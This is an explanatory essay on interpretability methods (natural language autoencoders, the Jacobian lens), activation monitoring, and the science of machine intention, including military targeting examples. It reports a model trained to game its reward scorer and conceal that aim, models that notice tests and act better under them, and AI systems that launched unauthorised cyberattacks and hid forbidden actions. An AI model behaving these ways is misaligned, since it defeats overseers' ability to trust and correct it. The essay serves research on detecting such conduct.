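Anthropic's researchers can see what Claude read and wrote, but nobody knows what an activation, a list of numbers in the middle of the network, stands for. The researchers therefore can't mark a description of an activation right or wrong. Instead, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, they train a second copy of Claude to work backwards from the description to the numbers.

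Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method in detail. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a single list of activations in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of the text. The measure of success is

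FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h is the original list, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average over many texts. The FVE, or fraction of variance explained, is 1 if the reconstructor rebuilds every list perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the team started with two unaltered copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they had Claude Opus 4.5 read thousands of passages and guess what a language model might be thinking at the end of each one, and trained the verbaliser to imitate those guesses before the round trips began.

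### Why a description can rebuild the numbers and still be wrong

Suppose a verbaliser wrote "tax law" whenever the activations represented rabbits, and the reconstructor had learned to turn "tax law" back into the pattern for rabbits. The reconstructor would recover the original activations perfectly, even though every description was false.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* produced something close to this in a small open model by starting the training with entirely implausible guesses instead of sensible ones. The system rebuilt the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. A high FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true, and the quality of the descriptions depends heavily on the initial guesses.

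Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so the two copies were not using a code hidden in the exact wording. But the mislabelling of rabbits as tax law might survive a paraphrase too.

Editing the descriptions is a better test. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written the word. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They steered Claude with the difference between the two results. "Rabbit" disappeared from its completions, and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. If the words in the descriptions had been unrelated to their ordinary meanings,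 this edit should not have changed the rhyme in that way.

Descriptions can also suggest hypotheses that researchers can check against other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. In one conversation, they mentioned it even before the user brought up vodka, the only obvious clue. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in Russian. They then found such examples in the training data.

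Many specific claims in the descriptions are still false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text Claude was reading, which can be checked against the text itself. It is an assumption that the same patterns hold for claims about what Claude believes or wants.

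One example shows how easily a reader could mistake the descriptions for proof of a lie. Claude used a calculating tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Claude had worked out 491 itself and noticed the conflict as it wrote, without having planned to deceive anyone. A separate trace of the features also showed Claude relying on its own earlier calculation.

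### Whether Claude knows it is being tested

The same researchers used the descriptions to look for a belief that Claude had not expressed. In the scenario where Claude can blackmail Kyle, Opus 4.6 declined. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 never suggested in its written reasoning that the situation was a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

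Nobody can look up what Claude believed, so the team checked whether the descriptions changed when its beliefs should have. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions did. By this measure, 4 per cent of real programming sessions showed awareness, and both of those sessions were about designing tests. The figure was above 5 per cent for 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. When the team rewrote the questions to sound more natural, awareness became less common or stayed about the same. It rose when they steered Claude towards a pattern associated with tests and fell when they steered Claude away from it.

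This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something like suspicion. It doesn't show how strong the suspicion is, because the count depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude had openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long answer.

In the most practical check, AI agents investigated a model with a hidden aim. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Agents that could read the descriptions worked out the underlying aim more often than agents that couldn't, even when they had no access to the training data. Descriptions from a later layer, however, mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the aim behind them.

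### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens produces a list of single words instead of paragraphs. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study in which Claude named Victor Hugo after they had swapped "Spanish" for "French". A Jacobian, in mathematics, is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. For one layer of the network, the researchers calculate

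J = average of (change in the final activations / small change in this layer's activations)

over 1,000 texts, counting the effects on later tokens as well as the current one. They then multiply a layer's activations h by J, and use the network's own last step, U, to convert the result into a score for every token:

scores = U × J × h

A routine rescaling comes before the last step. Suppose a layer has two neurons. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score of "rabbit", and raising the second by 1 adds 1 to the score of "tax". Activations of (3, 1) then give "rabbit" a score of 6 and "tax" a score of 1, so "rabbit" tops the list.

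Averaging removes connections that hold in only one text. If a user tells Claude to write "rabbit" whenever it sees French, the pattern for French will make "rabbit" more likely in that conversation. It won't do so across 1,000 unrelated texts, so the lens should not confuse French with "rabbit". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the last step directly to a middle layer, as though every layer stored information in the same form.

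In one check that the words matter, the researchers changed the sport that Claude had silently chosen. When they swapped the lens's patterns for the two sports, the new sport was among Claude's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. The lens also found "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "fake" and "fictional" in some safety tests. When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional", Claude sometimes behaved worse, which suggests that suspecting a test had improved its behaviour.

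A list of words doesn't show how they fit together. "Trick" might refer to Claude's own plan, to a user's plan that Claude has noticed, or to a character's plan in a story. Claude also can't keep a word out of its activations entirely. When the researchers told it to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, the concept still appeared in the lens more often than when they hadn't mentioned it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. So a word can appear in the lens without Claude intending to act on it.

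The lens also misses some things. It has entries only for single tokens, although many ideas take several, and its output for roughly the first third of the network is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate J for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

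An outside test was less favourable. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens on two small models from 2019. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of one model and at 22 of the 23 layers of the other, and its advantage at the remaining layer was negligible. Much larger models may organise information differently, so this doesn't refute the results from Claude, but researchers should test the lens on each model before relying on it.

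### From explaining models to monitoring them

The two largest groups working on these methods have both scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had aimed to break networks into parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour, but it now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

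One reason is that models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which a transcript may not show.

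Some of these tools need too much computation to run continuously. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication for each activation. It could monitor everything, and the tools that need more computation could then examine the few answers it flags, but they would not catch a lie that the probe had missed.

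The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. But Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because a model's written reasoning may reveal less and less.

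## Can a machine's intention be found before it acts?

A monitor that detects when a model is lying may still not show what the model will do next. In *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) called for a science of AI intentions that would determine this before a machine acts.

Maoz takes his example from war. Armed forces often promise that a person will approve any use of deadly force. He thinks this offers false comfort, because that person can't tell why the machine recommends what it does. He imagines an AI system directing a drone to destroy a munitions factory. The system selects a storage building, because the munitions inside will explode and wreck the site, and reports a high chance of success. The operator sees a lawful target and approves the strike. But the system has also calculated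 that the explosions will damage a nearby children's hospital, and that the factory will burn down while emergency crews are busy there.

Maoz uses the term "intention gap" for the distance between what such a system calculates and what its overseer can understand in time. He wants to close it by combining interpretability with the neuroscience of intention. *The Neuroscience of Intentions and Agency*, the website of a large research project linked to Maoz, lists judging what intentions, if any, AI has as one practical use of the field. An intention here means an inner state that represents a future action or outcome, commits the system to it and guides what it does. His plan depends on neuroscientists being able to recognise such a state in people, and they still disagree about whether they can.

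### Brain signals before a movement

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked volunteers to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it. The volunteers watched a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and afterwards reported where it was when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before a voluntary movement.

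The potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the volunteers reported that they felt the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously, though he thought people could still cancel them in the time that remained. If he was right, someone with good enough instruments could know what a person was about to do before that person knew.

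Both figures are open to doubt. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep just after people pressed a button, and this made the participants report deciding later. The participants were evidently inferring the time of the urge partly from when they thought they had acted. The readiness potential is also too faint to see clearly in the recording of a single movement. Libet had to align about 40 recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it.

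Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued in 2012 that this averaging can make random noise look like a gradual build-up. In their model, the level of activity x changes from moment to moment by

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + random noise

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and Δt is a short interval. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Suppose I is 0.1 and k is 0.5. The push and the leak cancel when x is 0.2, so x hovers around that level. If the threshold is 0.3, x reaches it only when the noise happens to raise it for a while. The average of x over the moments before each crossing slopes upwards because it includes only stretches that ended in a crossing. Similarly, the average temperature rises in the days before each year's hottest day, even though nothing at the start of those days determined that the hottest day was coming.

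On this account, the decision comes when x crosses the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement and close to when people say they felt the urge. Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting volunteers with clicks at random moments and asking them to move as soon as they heard one. The model predicted that the fastest responses would come when x was already high by chance. Before the click, the recordings for the fastest responses showed a drift like the readiness potential, though nobody could have been preparing for a click they didn't expect.

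Other evidence suggests that more than noise precedes a movement. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside patients' brains. Using 256 neurons, they predicted single movements with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patients reported deciding. But an early signal does not necessarily commit a person to moving. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had a computer show people a stop signal when it detected their readiness potential. People could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began.

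In a 2019 study, Maoz and his colleagues asked people to choose between two charities by pressing a key with the left or right hand. In some rounds the choice could determine which charity received $1,000, while in others both would receive $500 either way. The readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was absent or much weaker before the ones that mattered. This fits Schurger's account, since noise may settle a choice when nothing else does. The study had only 18 participants, and they were responding to names on a screen, so their choices were less spontaneous than Libet's wrist flicks. Still, it suggests that the readiness potential, the best-known sign of a coming action in the brain, is least useful for predicting decisions that matter, which are the ones people most want to predict.

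More recently, in *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, Maoz described recordings from electrodes inside the brain during a competitive task. His team could reliably decode a person's commitment to act from this brain activity. Participants had only a limited ability to steer the activity, even when doing so would have helped them win. A signal that people can't easily disguise would be very useful in a monitor.

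All this work is mainly about whether and when a person will move. Maoz's operator already knew that the drone would strike, and needed to know why the system had chosen that building. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) come closer to what he needs. They take five features of intentional action from neuroscientists' models: the level of conflict, cognitive control, memory, how far the action originates within the agent, and the complexity of its pattern. They turn each into a mathematical measure that could apply to people or machines. This is an outline of a definition, and it can't be better than the models of human intention it builds on.

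### Which outcomes a machine intends

Another approach defines intention by the reasons for a choice and leaves brain signals out. According to Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In symbols, with EU for expected utility (the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by their probabilities),

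EU(chosen action) ≤ EU(other action, with the outcome guaranteed)

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 10 and the garage at 4, so the fire brings him 6 and leaving the garage alone brings him 0. If he were guaranteed the payment anyway, leaving the garage alone would bring him 10 and he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still bring him 0 and he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

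Sometimes several reasons lead to an action only in combination. Alice may give to charity to help people, look generous and pay less tax, though none of these reasons alone would have persuaded her. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test. The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it could stop resisting if it were guaranteed to stay on anyway.

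An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not intend to run him over.

Researchers can't look up a neural network's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. One test used a program that had learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, the reason it went there. A program trained with coins in many places changed course.

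They also tried the test on GPT-4. Someone who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

Another example shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, but it's more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Changing a prompt rarely changes only one thing, so researchers would have to try several wordings that guarantee the same outcome before trusting the result.

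### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best evidence of a plan inside a language model comes from poetry. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude adds two numbers also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This suggests that Claude looked for a rhyme before starting the line, although it writes one token at a time and could have improvised until the last word.

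When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "green". Across 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the added word about 70 per cent of the time. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the strongest evidence is that the change worked only at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. If adding a word had merely made Claude more likely to write it, the change should have worked later too. Editing a written description of a later Claude model's activations could also change its rhyme, as the last section explained.

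Attempts to find such plans in smaller models have had mixed results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered openly available models by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed both the rhyme and some of the words leading up to it. But when they gave an unsteered model those new leading words, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. A steered model was also just as likely to reach the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones. These models seem to choose a rhyme in advance but do little to choose earlier words that lead to it.

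Model size may explain part of the difference from Claude. In *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers tried to make two Google models end a line with "light" or "night". They could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in the one with 9 billion parameters and 50 per cent in the one with 27 billion. It was easier to steer the models towards a family of rhymes than towards one word.

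*Planning or Improvisation?* reports a clear failure in much smaller models. The word the researchers added appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, but it never redirected the rhyme. The change affected only the next word. These models may not plan their rhymes at all. But the tools for finding features were much cruder than Anthropic's, so they may have missed a plan.

Whether Claude's planned rhyme counts as an intention depends on what else an intention requires. In an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses five typical marks of intention, drawing partly on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work. The table shows how they apply to the rhyme.

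| Mark | What it means | Evidence from Claude's rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of action | The state helps to bring something about and doesn't just describe it | Fairly good, since changing the state changes the line |
| Distance in time | The state can concern a later action | Some, but only a line ahead |
| Abstraction | The state can leave details open | Some, since the words before the rhyme remain open |
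| Planning | The state shapes the steps towards the goal | Strong |
| Commitment | The system settles on one option and sticks to it | Weak |

Commitment is the weakest because "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and both can influence the line. A person may want to visit Denmark and Thailand next week, but someone who intends to go to Denmark has stopped treating Thailand as an option. Claude seems to lean towards one rhyme without ruling out the others. Since it picks tokens partly at random, running the same prompt again may give a different rhyme.

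This may underestimate how committed a model can be. People also keep rival options in mind before they decide, and can cancel a movement after their brains have begun to prepare it. Once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", few endings other than "rabbit" make sense. A model that writes out a plan and rereads it at every step is even more committed to it, though it can still abandon the plan, as people do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also gives some evidence that earlier states matter later, since Claude drew on its earlier activations when judging whether it had meant to write the word "bread".

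Williams calls his overall result "mixed" in an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more skeptical in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right about meaning, a model could still plan, just as a chess program can prepare a sacrifice without meaning anything by a bishop move. For safety, the more pressing question is what the plan will cause, regardless of whether it belongs to the character the model plays or to the network underneath.

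### Judging machines by what they do

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure how much a system behaves like something with intentions, without looking inside it. Evaluators would give it planning problems, tasks that need several tools, and interruptions. They would then score it from 0 to 4 on purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), persistence over time (T) and coherence (C), and take the average:

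score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

The score determines one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). An imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which is level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari would require a lawyer to approve its important clauses. They stress that nobody has yet validated the measure, and that a system might behave differently during an evaluation.

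Their score could help a company decide how closely to supervise a system. It couldn't identify the hidden reason in Maoz's example, because it measures how purposeful a system is, not what its purposes are. Averaging is also a problem. The drone's targeting system might score 4 for purpose, foresight and coherence, 2 for persistence, and 0 for volition because it acts only on orders. Its average would be 2.8, or level 2, which Chiappetta and Mahari suggest could be an appropriate limit. But a system that only follows orders can still choose a terrible way to carry them out.

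One online reply to Maoz argues that researchers should stop looking for intentions altogether. It argues that AI systems are statistical machines, and that saying one intends a strike is as misleading as saying a thermostat wants a room to be warm. It endorses interpretability as a way to take a mechanism apart, but recommends judging AI systems by their measured error rates instead. It proposes running hundreds of tests under realistic conditions, publishing the results, and allowing AI into targeting only where it does better than the people already doing the job. It also recommends replacing one large system with several small ones that are easier to test, such as one that estimates civilian harm and another that checks whether the intelligence is out of date.

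The reply's main example is the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and was probably due to outdated data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system. If so, there was no hidden intention for Maoz's science to find. A system that believed the school was a military site would be like Louis, who did not know whom he had hit. Checking the date of the information might have been enough to catch the error, and Maven's maker has since changed the system to recheck its intelligence before it recommends a target.

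The reply describes AI's part in the strike with more confidence than the public evidence supports. In late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and AI's role remained unresolved, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). But the reply's demand for evidence that AI does better than people is justified. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm.

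Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would count a thermostat as intending to keep the room warm, because it stops heating once something else guarantees the warmth. They accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems. The thermostat is a weaker objection than it looks, because the test can identify which outcome is driving a system's behaviour whether or not the system has a mind. Legal intent need not describe a person's inner life either. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has long used intent to assign blame and manage risk, and often infers or imputes it. So whether machines "really" have intentions matters less than whether looking for them reveals dangers that ordinary tests miss.

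Ordinary tests will miss some failures, because nobody can try every situation. If a system fails with probability p in each independent test, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 3 times in 1,000 on average therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, so a perfect record doesn't rule out that failure rate. Keating reports that the American campaign struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. With the same failure rate, about three of the recommendations behind those strikes would have been failures.

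Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble the war. The first CoinRun program would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the far right, and failed only when somebody moved it. Language models can also recognise some tests and behave better in them. An opponent in a war would deliberately create situations that no tester had thought of.

Reading a model's activations doesn't completely avoid this problem, since probes and decoders can also fail on unfamiliar cases. But they may fail in different situations from a behavioural test, which would be a good reason to use both.

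### What each method could show about the drone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that striking the storage building has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the factory, and striking the main hall has a 70 per cent chance. One targeting system rates the storage building higher because damage to the hospital will draw the fire crews away. Another rates it higher because exploding munitions do more damage, and the fire crews make no difference. Both systems would show the operator the same target and the same 90 per cent.

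The two systems differ under Ward and colleagues' definition. If damage to the hospital were guaranteed even when the drone struck the main hall, the first system's chance of success there would rise from 70 to 90 per cent, because the fire crews would be busy. The main hall would then be just as good a target, so the system intends the damage as a means. The second system's chance would stay at 70 per cent, so the damage is a side effect.

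Testers could check this in a simulation by telling each system that the fire crews were already busy elsewhere. They should also make the main hall slightly easier to strike, since a system that found the two targets equally good might not change its choice. Only the first system should then switch to the main hall. But the testers would have to suspect that the fire crews mattered, and in Maoz's example nobody suspected this.

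The difference in intention may matter less to the operator than the damage itself. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on hospitals and require commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, so the operator would need to know about the hospital in both cases. The reply to Maoz proposes a separate program that estimates civilian harm. Such a program could have warned the operator without any theory of intention, if its map was up to date and included the hospital.

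Such a program can look only for the kinds of harm its designers thought of. A system that wanted to delay the fire crews might instead block a bridge or cut off the water supply, and the program might not count either as civilian harm. Interpretability could help by suggesting what to test. If features for fire crews were active while the system compared targets, investigators could change those features and see whether its choice changed. The rhyme experiments show that this can work for a single word a few tokens ahead, but nobody has shown that it works for a military plan with many steps. Features for fire crews might also be active only because the system was predicting the effects of a fire.

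Even if the machine had a readiness potential, detecting it would not have helped the operator, because a signal that a strike is coming doesn't explain the choice of target. Neuroscience is more useful for showing how to test such a signal. Researchers should compare decisions that matter with ones that don't, and check whether the system can still change course after the signal appears. They should also include cases in which no action followed, since Schurger's noise looked like a decision only because researchers had aligned their recordings to movements people actually made.
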